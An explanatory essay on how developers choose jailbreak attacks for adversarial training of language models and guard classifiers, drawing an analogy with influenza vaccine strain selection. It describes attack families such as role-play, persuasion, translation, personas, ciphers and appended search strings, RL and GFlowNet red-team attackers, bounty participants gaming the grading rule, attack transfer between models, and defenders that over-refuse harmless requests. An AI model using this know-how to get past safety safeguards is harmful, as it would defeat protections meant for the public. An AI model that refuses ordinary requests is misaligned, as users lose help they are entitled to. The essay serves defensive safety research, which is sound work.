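# Choosing which attacks to train AI models against, with lessons from vaccine strain selection

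## What is being chosen when a model is trained against attacks?

Adversarial training is a method for making AI models safer by training them on attacks together with the right responses. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn during safety training to refuse some requests, such as those for help building a weapon. People regularly find ways to phrase these requests that get past the refusal. Developers collect these attacks, train the next version of the model on them, and release it. The model's safety then depends on how it handles the attacks people try after the release, which the developer could not see when choosing the training attacks.

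Health bodies face a similar constraint with influenza. They choose the strains for each season's vaccine months ahead, while the virus keeps changing. They have done this for decades and have records of how their choices turned out, so their experience may help people choose which attacks to train models against.

### Jailbreaks and red teaming

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safety training should prevent. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) treats jailbreaks as the language-model form of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a machine-learning system err. It counts adversarial examples among the field's unsolved problems. Red teaming means attacking one's own AI system to find its failures. Some red teamers are people, and others are programs, often language models, that write and refine attacks automatically.

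The effort needed to jailbreak a model varies greatly between developers. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported a test of four leading models under identical conditions. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300.

Attacks that work in the same way form an attack family. One family wraps a request in a story or a role, another uses persuasion techniques, another translates the request into a language that is rare in the training data, and another appends character strings found by a search program. The attack distribution of a set is the kinds of attack it contains and the share of each.

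### Training the model or training its guard

A developer can use a set of attacks to train the main model or a separate classifier. Training the main model on the attacks teaches it to refuse similar ones. A classifier reads the main model's inputs or outputs and blocks what looks harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one classifier for inputs and one for outputs. The developers wrote rules about harmful and permissible content and generated synthetic training examples from them, so they could extend the classifiers to a new threat by changing the rules. They also trained the classifiers on large pools of harmless text to keep false alarms down.

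*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) presented a successor that judges each response in the context of the whole conversation. It refused 0.05% of production traffic, and in over 1,700 hours of red teaming, no attack produced answers to all eight target questions with detail comparable to an unguarded model's. According to the launch text in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, when a request to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is flagged, another model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. Developers commonly use model alignment and blocking safeguards together, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists them as separate layers.

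Developers have to choose which attacks to train on for the guard as much as for the main model, and the mathematics is the same for both. Below, "the model" can mean either.

### The average attack and the worst attack

Write θ for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and *a* for an attack. The loss L(θ, *a*) is high when the attack gets its harmful output and low when the model responds as it should. Let Q be the distribution of attacks in training. The simplest form of adversarial training looks for the parameters with the lowest expected loss:

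$$\min_\theta R_Q(\theta), \qquad R_Q(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim Q}\,[L(\theta, a)]$$

The training objective is an average over attacks, weighted by each attack's share of the training distribution Q. Suppose 70% of the training attacks are role-play and 30% are translations. Lowering the loss on role-play by 0.1 then improves the objective by 0.07, while the same progress on translations improves it by 0.03. A family of attacks with no share contributes nothing, and the model learns about it only if it happens to resemble attacks that are included. The developer chooses Q, even when that just means using whatever attacks are available.

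The other classic objective ignores shares and looks at the single most damaging attack in a permitted set A:

$$\min_\theta \max_{a \in A} L(\theta, a)$$

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) made this min-max form central to the field. An inner step searches for the version of an input that does the most harm, and an outer step adjusts the parameters to reduce that harm. The method needs a precise definition of the attacks the model should resist, so the developer must still choose the boundary of A. When there are several types of attack, the developer can average the error over the types or take the maximum. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) observes that the average shows most clearly how robustness to one type trades off against robustness to another, but that it is not the best measure for security. This is because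 an attacker who is free to choose will use whichever type works.

Much current training of language models mixes the two objectives. It averages over a dataset of harmful prompts and, for each prompt, searches for the worst small change to the numerical representation that the model computes from the text. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, added a dial between average and worst case. Their method, WARDEN, minimises the worst expected loss over all distributions Q′ close to Q. Leaving out a small stabilising penalty, the objective is

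$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q' :\, \mathrm{KL}(Q' \| Q) \le \epsilon} R_{Q'}(\theta)$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another, and ε is the permitted departure. In practice this amounts to giving each attack a weight proportional to exp(L/t), where *t* is the dial. Take two equally common attacks with losses of 1 and 0. At *t* = 10 the harder one gets about 52% of the weight, at *t* = 1 it gets 73%, and at *t* = 0.2 more than 99%. On the model Mistral-7B, one version of WARDEN cut the average attack success rate from 44.1% to 20.6%, though the test used only 40 harmful requests.

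WARDEN can emphasise the rare and difficult attacks in the training set, but it cannot add a missing family. KL is infinite for any Q′ that gives weight to an attack absent from Q, so no such Q′ counts as "close".

### The attacks that come later

Let P be the distribution of attacks that the model faces after release, which nobody knows at the time of training. The developer wants R_P(θ) to be small, but training reduces R_Q(θ). The subject here is the difference, R_P(θ) − R_Q(θ).

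Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, come closest to stating the problem this way for language models. They distinguish the risk on a finite training set from the risk over the true distribution of language, and argue that existing methods put their effort into finding the worst change to each training prompt while the prompts themselves cover too little. That would explain why models that withstand elaborate optimised attacks still give way when someone puts the request into the past tense or another language. They also prove a bound, which in the present notation, for a loss between 0 and 1, becomes

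$$|R_P(\theta) - R_Q(\theta)| \le \mathrm{TV}(P, Q)$$

Here TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no attacks in common. If a fifth of later attacks belong to families missing from Q, and the rest follow Q exactly, the distance is 0.2 and the success rate after release can exceed the rate on Q by at most 20 percentage points. The increase is smaller if training on some families also protects against others, which is called cross-protection. If all later attacks belong to families missing from Q, the bound is 1 and guarantees nothing.

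Older work on image classifiers splits the gap in a way that helps in reading experiments. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, argued that adversaries change their methods, so a defence needs testing on attacks it did not meet in training. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, formally defined this idea using a "source" threat that the defender trains against and a stronger, unknown "target" threat that arrives later. The total gap is the sum of a sample gap, which arises because the training set is a finite sample of the source attacks, and a threat-model gap, which arises because the target attacks differ from the source attacks. Collecting more attacks of the same kind shrinks only the sample gap.

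### Measuring protection: the word "purple"

In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) tested defences on the deliberately harmless rule that a model must never output the word "purple", which makes it clear whether an attack has worked. On ordinary questions that invite the word, one undefended model had an attack success rate (the share of attempts that obtain the forbidden output) of 89%. After the researchers trained three small models on 2,841 such questions, the rate on 285 new questions fell to zero. When they added strings of characters found by automated search to the end of the questions, the rate rose above 96%.

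So the researchers also trained against the strings, adding ten of them to half of the training questions. They then used ten other strings as held-out attacks, which are attacks that a developer keeps out of training to see whether protection carries over. These strings had a success rate of zero on all three models. But when the researchers ran the search again against the newly trained models, the new strings succeeded 91% to 100% of the time.

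In the terms of Dai and colleagues, the sample gap had vanished and the threat-model gap was nearly as large as it could be. The ten held-out strings came from the same process as the ten training strings, so they tested performance on Q. The last attack came from an adaptive attacker, one who studies a defence and designs attacks against it, so the training itself had changed P. Two things soften the result. The attackers had full access to the models' internals, which users of a commercial chatbot lack. The training also made attacks harder to find, and on one model the second search needed more than four times as many steps as the first.

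Outside such a clean setting, the success rate is harder to interpret. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat it as an estimate that depends on a distribution of harmful goals, the attacker's resources and the rule for counting a success. An attack that works once in a hundred tries has a 1% success rate if the attacker gets one try. With 392 tries, the number used in one published comparison, it has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. The judge that decides whether an attack succeeded, usually another language model, also makes mistakes. In one of the paper's worked examples, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, but their measured rates are 60% and 46%, even though the judge is right 80% of the time on each.

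A held-out test shows the effect of the choice of Q most clearly when nothing else changes. In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained two defenders by the same procedure and varied only the training attacks. The first defender trained on attacks that another model had discovered by trial and error, without templates to copy. The second trained on attacks from a single known method. Across five attack families, the average score for harmful output fell by 43.2% for the first defender and 28.6% for the second, even though the second had trained on one of the five families. The experiment used only one model, of 8 billion parameters, and on one of the two sets of translated requests the first defender did slightly worse than before training.

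The choice of attacks can also cause over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests that resemble attacks. A model that declined to talk about grapes or lavender would do very well on the purple rule but be less useful. The first CHASE defender refused none of 100 ordinary requests, but it answered only 44.4% of 250 safe requests written to look like unsafe ones, and only 8% of those set in games or fiction. Its training attacks had relied heavily on fictional framing, so Q also determined which harmless requests it refused. One WARDEN model brought its attack success rate to zero but managed only 65% on a set of simple harmless queries. Deployed products have this problem too. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%. Because of over-refusal, Artificial Analysis'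 *Toward a safer future* (2026) scores models on refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones together.

### Influenza in brief

The influenza virus has two surface proteins, haemagglutinin (HA) and neuraminidase (NA). The immune system recognises them and makes antibodies, proteins that bind to the virus and help fight the infection. A vaccine prompts the body to make antibodies before the virus arrives. As the virus copies itself, small genetic changes alter the surface proteins until existing antibodies recognise them less well. This is called antigenic drift. CDC's *How Flu Viruses Can Change* notes that antibodies against one flu virus usually also work against its close relatives, which is the original meaning of cross-protection, but that a single change at an important place on HA can weaken this protection.

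A strain is a particular variant of the virus. Virologists express the difference between two strains as antigenic distance, which is how much less effectively antibodies raised against one strain neutralise the other, usually counted in twofold steps. They call it a mismatch when the vaccine strain differs antigenically from the circulating strains.

The timing depends largely on manufacture. *Timely vaccine strain selection and genomic surveillance improve evolutionary forecast accuracy* (Huddleston and Bedford, 2025) explains that most influenza vaccine is still grown in chicken eggs and takes six to eight months to develop. The vaccine contains one virus for each of three groups. WHO's *Recommended composition of influenza virus vaccines* (2026) named the three for the 2026–2027 northern season on 27 February, including a virus like A/Missouri/11/2025 for the H1N1 group. Vaccination starts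 around October. *Near-real time mapping of the human neutralizing antibody landscape to influenza* (Bloom, 2026) estimates that strains are chosen about nine months before the vaccine is used, and the season peaks roughly a year after the decision. In that year H3N2, the fastest-changing group, typically gains three or four changes in its HA protein. Sometimes a new variant appears too late to be included, as subclade K did for the Southern Hemisphere's 2026 vaccine, according to CIDRAP's *WHO updates all 3 viral strains*.

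Vaccine effectiveness is the percentage by which vaccination lowers the risk of illness under ordinary conditions. If a vaccine is 40% effective, six vaccinated people fall ill for every ten who would have fallen ill without it. The 43.2% in the CHASE experiment is also a relative reduction, but it measures how harmful the outputs were in a laboratory test. The table lists the parallels that make the comparison tempting. Each rests on an assumption that the evidence may or may not support.

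| Training against attacks | Influenza vaccination | What the comparison assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Strain | Some measure of distance between attacks predicts how far protection carries |
| Training set (Q) | Vaccine composition | A few well-chosen examples can stand for their relatives |
| Attacks after release (P) | Strains that circulate in the season | What comes later depends little on what the defender chose |
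| Success rate of held-out attacks, compared with an untrained model | Vaccine effectiveness | The test attacks resemble those that people really use |

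## Where do training attacks come from, and what does each source miss?

The training distribution Q depends on how a developer collects attacks, since developers rarely choose them one by one. Every method finds some kinds of attack more easily than others. Developers pay people to attack the model, gather jailbreaks from its users, train other models to attack it, search for attacks to fill a grid of topics and styles, and generate attacks from written rules.

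### Red teamers and users

A bounty programme pays outsiders for attacks that work. Anthropic ran one on a prototype of the classifiers described in *Constitutional Classifiers*. Perez and Sharma report that Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 took an active part. They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives, and Anthropic paid up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the attack got answered to that standard. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours and submitted 113 reports, none of which met the standard on all ten questions.

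Participants tried role-play, encodings, gradual escalation over several turns, and splitting a task into innocent-looking parts, but the most successful reports mostly exploited the payment rule. Some participants reworded a question until it sounded harmless, and others drew out very long answers that collected points through sheer volume. Perez and Sharma concluded that the attackers had targeted the weakest part of the system, the grading. When they ran a sample of the participants' prompts on a model with no safety training, only about 16% got an answer detailed enough to count, probably because the rewording had changed what the prompts asked for. A developer who trained on all of these prompts as attacks would partly be teaching the model to refuse harmless questions.

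A bounty also finds few attacks of the kinds it doesn't reward. Participants were paid for answers with half the detail, so they had less reason to look for stronger attacks. More than 30 reports answered the easiest question and only four answered the hardest, so a training set of successful attacks would have few examples on the hardest topics. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so the attacks that got past it may differ from those people would use against a normal product.

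Users' conversations are a better record of what people try. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers have mined them for attack tactics, and the dataset *JailbreaksOverTime* collects such attacks. This source over-represents popular attacks, since thousands of people can copy one template. It also misses attacks that nobody noticed. If a developer uses a classifier to find jailbreaks in its logs, an attack that fools both the model and the classifier never reaches the training set.

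### Why an attacker rewarded only for success narrows

People are slow and expensive, so developers also train models to attack. The attacker model writes a prompt, the target model answers, and a judge scores the answer. Reinforcement learning then makes the attacker more likely to write prompts like those that scored well. Let π(*a*) be the probability that the attacker produces attack *a*, and r(*a*) the reward for it. The objective is

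$$\max_\pi \sum_a \pi(a)\, r(a)$$

Suppose three attacks succeed 90%, 80% and 30% of the time. An attacker earns an average reward of 0.67 if it uses them equally often and 0.9 if it uses only the best one. Replacing the best attack with the 80% attack, even occasionally, lowers that average. Maximising average reward therefore means repeating the best attack endlessly, even if the second-best works nearly as well and exposes a different weakness.

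Researchers usually add a penalty, with weight λ, for drifting from the attacker's starting language model. The ideal attacker then produces each attack with probability proportional to π₀(*a*)·exp(r(*a*)/λ), where π₀ is the starting model and r is the reward. If the starting model produces the 90% and 80% attacks equally often, the better one becomes 2.7 times as common with a λ of 0.1 and about 22,000 times as common with a λ of 0.01. The penalty keeps the attacks varied only if it is strong relative to the differences in reward.

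In *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained an attacker with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm. The attacker ended up writing almost the same prompt every time.

### Producing attacks in proportion to their reward

The alternative that Lee and colleagues propose is a form of distribution matching. They train the attacker so that its chance of producing an attack is proportional to the reward R(*a*):

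$$\pi(a) = \frac{R(a)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_a R(a)$$

If R is simply the success rate, the three attacks above get 45%, 40% and 15% of the probability. The training method is a generative flow network, or GFlowNet. Nobody can list every possible attack to compute Z, so the method learns an estimate of Z along with the attacker by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(a) = \left(\log \frac{Z\,\pi(a)}{R(a)}\right)^2$$

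The loss is zero when the attacker produces *a* exactly as often as its reward warrants. It rises when the attacker produces *a* too rarely or too often, so the attacker no longer benefits from repeating a strong attack.

The hard part is defining R. Lee and colleagues multiplied a score for how harmful the target's answers were by a score for how natural the prompt read, with a setting for how sharply each score counted. If harmfulness counts too sharply, the attacks become less varied again, and if it counts too little, they stop working. Against Gemma-2B, a small safety-trained model from Google, the GFlowNet's attacks succeeded only 12% of the time. The researchers therefore added a second stage, in which they retrained the original language model to imitate, with equal weight, all the high-scoring prompts they had gathered from the attacker's search. The success rate rose to 85%.

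They then tried 1,024 prompts from each attacker on ten other models. The REINFORCE attacker had succeeded 98% of the time on Gemma-2B. Its prompts worked 91% of the time on one other model and never on the remaining nine. The two-stage attacker's prompts worked on all ten, with success rates from 23% to 77%. These models are old and mostly small, but the difference between the attackers is large. Later methods such as Stable-GFlowNet have the same aim.

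### An attacker that narrows while it improves

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured the narrowing step by step. The attacker was a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, and the defender was Phi-4-mini, a smaller model from Microsoft. In every round, the attacker was updated twice and the defender once.

For each update, the attacker wrote 16 attacks on each of 96 harmful requests. An attack earned a reward of 1 if a classifier judged that it had worked on the current defender, and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each attack with the others on the same request:

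$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here r̄ is the average reward in the group of 16 and σ is its standard deviation. If two of the 16 attacks succeed, they each get a value of about 2.6 and become more likely, while the others each get about −0.4 and become less likely. The calculation does not depend on whether the two successful attacks resemble each other. The defender then learned to answer the successful attacks with a short refusal, and training on harmless requests helped it keep answering such requests.

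After every attacker update, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 requests kept out of training. An embedding model turned every attack into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Let d_b(u) be the average cosine distance between the attacks on request *b* after *u* updates. Attack Diversity Retention (ADR) is then

$$\mathrm{ADR}(u) = \frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}$$

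A value of 1 means the attacks are as spread out as the untrained attacker's, and 0.75 means a quarter of that spread is gone. Tava ran the experiment three times, with 24 attacker updates per run. In the table, success means the first attack on a request worked against the original defender, so the increase comes only from the attacker's learning.

| After 24 attacker updates | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
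|---|---|---|---|
| ADR (95% interval) | 0.63 (0.57–0.70) | 0.61 (0.54–0.68) | 0.63 (0.57–0.70) |
| ADR for attacks of similar length | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| First-attempt success, before and after | 4% → 85% | 0% → 58% | 0% → 77% |
| Average attack length, relative to the start | 1.89 | 1.16 | 2.07 |
| Share of successes that used hypothetical framing | 79% | 63% | 32% |

The attackers lost 37% to 39% of their spread while becoming far more successful. In two of the three runs, the attacks first became more varied, with ADR reaching 1.41 and 1.66. ADR first fell below 0.75 between updates 10 and 12 in all three runs, so a developer who checked diversity only in the first few updates might have missed the loss.

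The mix of attack families changed too. Across the three runs, hypothetical framing, which presents the request as fiction or a thought experiment, rose from 14% of successful attacks in the first three updates to 63% in the last three. Requests for the content in another format fell from 53% to 16%, and claims of authority almost disappeared. A defender trained late in this process is therefore exposed mostly to one family. This may also increase over-refusal, since the CHASE defender that had trained on many fictional attacks later refused most safe requests set in fiction. Tava found little increase in over-refusal, but tested it on 56 general prompts, which would not reveal a problem specific to fiction.

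Some of the measured loss of diversity comes from attack length. Long attacks tend to lie closer together in the embedding space, and the attacks grew longer during training. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the loss shrank to about 30%, and the intervals now included losses of less than a quarter, though still not zero. Tava also decided to stop, partly for budget reasons, after seeing that diversity had fallen in all three runs, which makes the intervals look more certain than they are. No run used a fixed defender, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the loss came from training the two models together.

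In April 2026, Padmakumar and colleagues at NVIDIA reported a milder version of the effect. They used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter attacker on a range of goals, which raised its average success rate on those goals from 34% to 85%. The training did not by itself make the attacks more diverse, and the untrained model's successful attacks were on average slightly more varied than those of the best of the trained attackers. But among the trained attackers, the more successful ones produced more varied attacks, which is the opposite of what happened over time in Tava's runs.

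A likely reason for the difference is the instructions. Padmakumar and colleagues gave their attacker a specific example of the goal and a suggested way to disguise it, and varied both from prompt to prompt. Tava deliberately left out any description of strategies. The NVIDIA team also tried a reward for diversity. This improved variety and success on new goals in some runs, but it made training less stable, and other runs collapsed and produced very poor attackers.

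### Filling a grid

Another way to keep attacks varied is to decide in advance which kinds the set must contain. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) presents Rainbow Teaming, an evolutionary search that does this using a grid, with topics of harm along one side and styles of attack along the other. A language model rewrites an existing prompt to fit another cell, and the search keeps the new prompt if it works better than the one already there. A very successful attack can replace only the prompt in its own cell, so the set stays varied. Meta used Rainbow Teaming to test and improve the safety of its Llama 3 models.

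The grid can hold only the topics and styles its designers thought of. If nobody has added a row for a new attack family, the search can't record it as a separate kind. The grid also fixes the shares in Q. With ten topics and ten styles, every style gets 10% of the training set, even if real attackers use one of them half the time and another almost never. An equal split is still a choice about Q, though it may be a sensible one when nobody knows what attackers will do next.

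### Generating attacks from written rules

The rules behind *Constitutional Classifiers* list harmful topics, such as acquiring restricted chemicals, and harmless ones, such as school chemistry. A model without safety training wrote requests on each topic, followed by harmful and harmless answers, and another model filtered out accidental refusals. Anthropic then made more examples by translating and paraphrasing these, applying known jailbreak techniques, and combining these changes.

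Perez and Sharma say they worked this way both because the rules are easy to change and because, in early experiments, training a model on successful red-team attacks did not carry over reliably, for instance from ordinary text to code. On a test set that included techniques absent from training, the guarded system blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. Classifiers generally did better when their training data contained more kinds of change.

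The training data leaves out whatever the rules leave out. For example, the classifiers for chemical weapons weren't trained to catch plans for a bank robbery. The styles of attack are similarly limited, because the changes made to the examples came from techniques the developers already knew.

The harmless rules matter almost as much as the harmful ones. Including them improved the classifiers' robustness by over 40%, because they helped the classifiers learn the boundary between harmful and harmless content. That boundary is still hard to draw in expert material. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder science test. More synthetic data does not always help. Anthropic also had a model write new attacks from descriptions of known techniques, but left this material out of the later classifiers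 because its "harmless" examples were too close to the harmful topics.

### Measuring coverage, and how a high score misleads

Embedding distance, which ADR uses, is easy to compute but can easily be inflated. Lee and colleagues tested an attacker with a novelty bonus on Llama-2-7B. Its prompts had an average distance of 0.85, but none of them worked. The two-stage GFlowNet attacker's prompts averaged 0.68, and 63% of them worked. Random text would score above both. Distance also depends on wording, so paraphrases of a single template can look like different attacks.

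Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak-Zero*, use several measures together. For diversity, they take 1,000 successful prompts for each safety policy, group them by meaning and count the distinct topics. For fidelity, they measure how closely the prompts resemble those of real users. For coverage, they calculate the share of policies that the attacker can break often enough:

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} \mathbf{1}\left[x_p > N\right]$$

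Here P is the number of policies, and x_p is the number of unique successful prompts the attacker finds for policy *p* in a fixed number of tries. The threshold N is a tenth of the tries. The full formula also averages over languages.

These measures can move in opposite directions, so coverage alone can hide a loss of variety within each policy. When the researchers tuned their attacker for success, coverage rose from 9 of the 14 policies to 13, but the average number of topics per policy fell from 196 to 182, and the prompts became less like those of real users.

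Coverage also depends on the target model. The same prompts covered 9 policies against Llama 3.1 and 11 against Qwen 2.5, because Qwen 2.5 was easier to break. The threshold also distorts coverage, since a policy that the attacker breaks 11% of the time counts in full, while one it breaks 9% of the time doesn't count.

A more basic problem is that policies and topics describe what the attacker wants, while attack families describe how the attack works. A set of attacks could score well on both measures, covering all 14 policies and hundreds of topics, even if every request were framed as a story. Training on that set would teach the model very little about attacks that use translation or ciphers.

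The trade-off between diversity and fidelity can change, however. Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues removed near-duplicates from the attacker's training data and added examples that favoured natural wording. The new attacker covered 321 topics for each of 12 policies, and its prompts were closer to real users' than the untuned attacker's. The researchers suggest prioritising diversity when the attacks are for safety training, and fidelity when estimating how often a product will fail with real users.

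There is some evidence that training on more varied material makes attacks less successful. Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026), in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, kept the harmful requests fixed, varied the unsafe answers they drew from the model, and then trained the model to avoid those answers. Attacks succeeded 24% of the time after training on the most diverse set, compared with 36% and 41% after training on sets from two other sampling methods. The study varied answers rather than attack prompts, so it supports training on varied prompts only indirectly.

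### Attacks found against a different model

Many training attacks come from attempts on some other model, including those in public collections and any that a developer gathers before the new model exists. Searching for attacks on a small model can also take less compute. Hu and colleagues, for example, tested their prompts on small Llama models first and sent only the best 30 per request to larger models. At least one of the 30 worked for 99.5% of requests on GPT-4o and 96% on Claude 3.5, both now several generations old.

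*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) studied when attacks carry over in this way. The researchers applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which produced 10,329 prompts. They collected ten responses to each prompt from each of 20 open-weight models in the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. An attack's strength on a model was the average score a judge gave the ten responses.

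To compare two models, the researchers gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they listed the 100 others that each model represented most similarly inside its network, and measured how much the two lists overlapped. The more similar two models were, the better an attack's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No pair of very similar models showed weak transfer, though some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer.

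They also changed the similarity on purpose by training one model to imitate another's answers to harmless requests, which in one pair raised the overlap from 0.28 to 0.42. Attacks developed on the imitating model then worked better on the model it had imitated, even though the imitating model had never seen the other respond to a harmful request. This makes it more likely that similarity itself helps attacks transfer. It also suggests that if a developer's new model resembles its previous one, attacks on the previous model are a better source of training attacks than attacks on an unrelated model.

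In the ICLR version of *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2026) report that attacks which give the model a persona transfer to other models far more often than attacks which use a cipher. They suggest that persona attacks exploit ways of representing language that many models share, while cipher attacks rely on the quirks of a single model. If so, attacks borrowed from other models will prepare a new model better for persona attacks than for attacks that exploit its own quirks, which the developer has to find by searching the new model directly.

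## Does training against some attacks protect against others?

Where a developer gets its training attacks matters little if training on any one kind protects against all the others. Experiments disagree widely on whether it does. In one, training on a single attack family gave almost no protection against closely related families. In another, training on no jailbreaks at all worked about as well as training on several kinds. The results differ partly because the experiments used different definitions of a new attack.

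### One procedure, two sets of attacks

CHASE, the June 2026 experiment in which Markasserithodi and colleagues changed only the training attacks, is the best place to start. The attacker was a 14-billion-parameter model whose instructions told it only to rewrite a request and keep the intent. For each rewrite it earned the reward

$$R = S_{\text{bypass}} \times I_{\text{intent}}$$

S is zero if the target refuses, and otherwise rises with how specific and convincing the answer is. I measures how far the answer does what the original request asked. Multiplying the two scores guards against rewording a request until it is harmless, which spoiled many bounty submissions. A rewrite with an S of 0.9 and an I of 0.1 gets a reward of 0.09, whereas averaging would give it 0.5. Under this reward, the attacker settled on stories, personas, hypothetical scenarios and academic settings.

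The defender was Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers first trained it with reinforcement learning on about 800 plain harmful requests and about 800 of the attacker's successful rewrites. After this stage, it refused 48% of the rewrites, up from none. The researchers then sampled many answers to each rewrite, kept the best refusal, and fine-tuned the model on these refusals mixed with ordinary helpful answers.

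The comparison defender used attacks from PAIR instead of the rewrites. PAIR is a known method in which an attacker model keeps revising its prompt after reading the target's replies. Both defenders were tested on PAIR and four other attack families: TAP, which extends PAIR with a branching search over many revisions; AutoDAN, which evolves prompts by mutation; PAP, which uses persuasion techniques; and translation.

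The measure was the StrongREJECT score, which a judge model computes for each answer:

$$\text{score} = (1 - r)\,\frac{c + s - 2}{8}$$

A refusal sets r to 1 and the score to 0. Otherwise the score depends on how convincing (c) and how specific (s) the answer is, each rated from 1 to 5. An answer rated 3 for each gets a score of 0.5. The table shows averages over two sets of 100 harmful requests.

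| Attack family | Base model | Trained on discovered attacks | Trained on PAIR attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| TAP | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| AutoDAN | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| PAP | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| Translation | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Mean | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.34 |

The means correspond to the reductions of 43.2% and 28.6% given earlier. The second figure overstates how well the PAIR-trained defender resists other attacks, because most of its improvement came on PAIR itself. Without the PAIR row, the reductions are 50.6% and 8.9%. Training on one known method therefore gave very little cross-protection. Even against TAP, which builds directly on PAIR, the score fell by only 11%. Similar algorithms can produce prompts that a model responds to differently.

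The researchers conclude that attacks discovered without templates capture something that fixed methods miss. They wanted to rule out the simpler explanation that any sufficiently varied set of attacks would work as well, but the comparison with PAIR can't do this because PAIR is a single method. Ruling it out would require a third defender trained on a mixture of known methods.

### Where the CHASE defender stayed weak, and what it cost

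The defender trained on discovered attacks did poorly against PAIR, an attacker that reads the defender's refusals and tries again. Training lowered the attack's score by only 24%. On one of the two request sets, the defender refused 11% of PAIR prompts both before and after training, and the score fell because its harmful answers became less convincing. Ready-made PAIR prompts from a public benchmark never succeeded, but a fixed list of prompts is a much easier test than an attacker that responds to refusals. Hand-written role-play templates from the same benchmark still worked 27.8% of the time.

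The problem with translated requests was different. On one request set, the model's refusal rate for them fell from 92% to 77% after training, and the score rose from 0.040 to 0.115. The PAIR-trained defender got worse by a similar amount on the same set, so the choice of attacks probably wasn't the cause. The researchers blame the fine-tuning, which seems to have slightly weakened the model's existing safety training in other languages.

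The researchers then trained the attacker against the new defender, trained the defender again on what the attacker found, and repeated the cycle. These extra rounds increased the mean reduction from 43.2% to 66.1% and then 76.0%, and lowered the PAIR score to about 0.25, but the translation score on the weaker set stayed above its starting value throughout.

The first round of training also made the model much less helpful. The defender answered only 44.4% of safe prompts on XSTest, a test of over-refusal. CHASE gives no XSTest figure for the untrained model, but *AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that the same base model refused just 7.6%. The two papers used different judges, but that can hardly explain a rise from about 8% to 56%. The defender's score on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, also fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10, with the largest losses in reasoning.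 CHASE reports no over-refusal results for the later rounds, so the 76.0% may have come with even more over-refusal.

### Broad training stops narrow attacks, but the reverse often fails

CHASE compared two training sets. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, compared four, and tested each against the attacks of the others. Their own attacker is a variant of the GFlowNet described earlier. The original has to learn the total reward Z, and errors in that estimate make training unstable. The new method looks at two attacks at a time:

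$$\mathcal{L}(a_1, a_2) = \left(\log\frac{\pi(a_1)}{\pi(a_2)} - \log\frac{R(a_1)}{R(a_2)}\right)^2$$

Z cancels out of the ratio. If one attack earns twice the reward of another, the loss is zero when the attacker produces it twice as often. The method skips pairs with nearly equal rewards, where the difference is mostly noise. It also gives no reward to prompts that contain very improbable words, because the judge sometimes gives gibberish a high score. Comparing pairs did no better than simpler ways of avoiding Z until the researchers began skipping the nearly equal pairs.

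The target was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba. With 1,024 prompts, the new attacker found about 134 distinct kinds of successful attack and the original GFlowNet found about 18, though both succeeded more than 92% of the time. An attacker trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, succeeded 92% of the time but found only three kinds.

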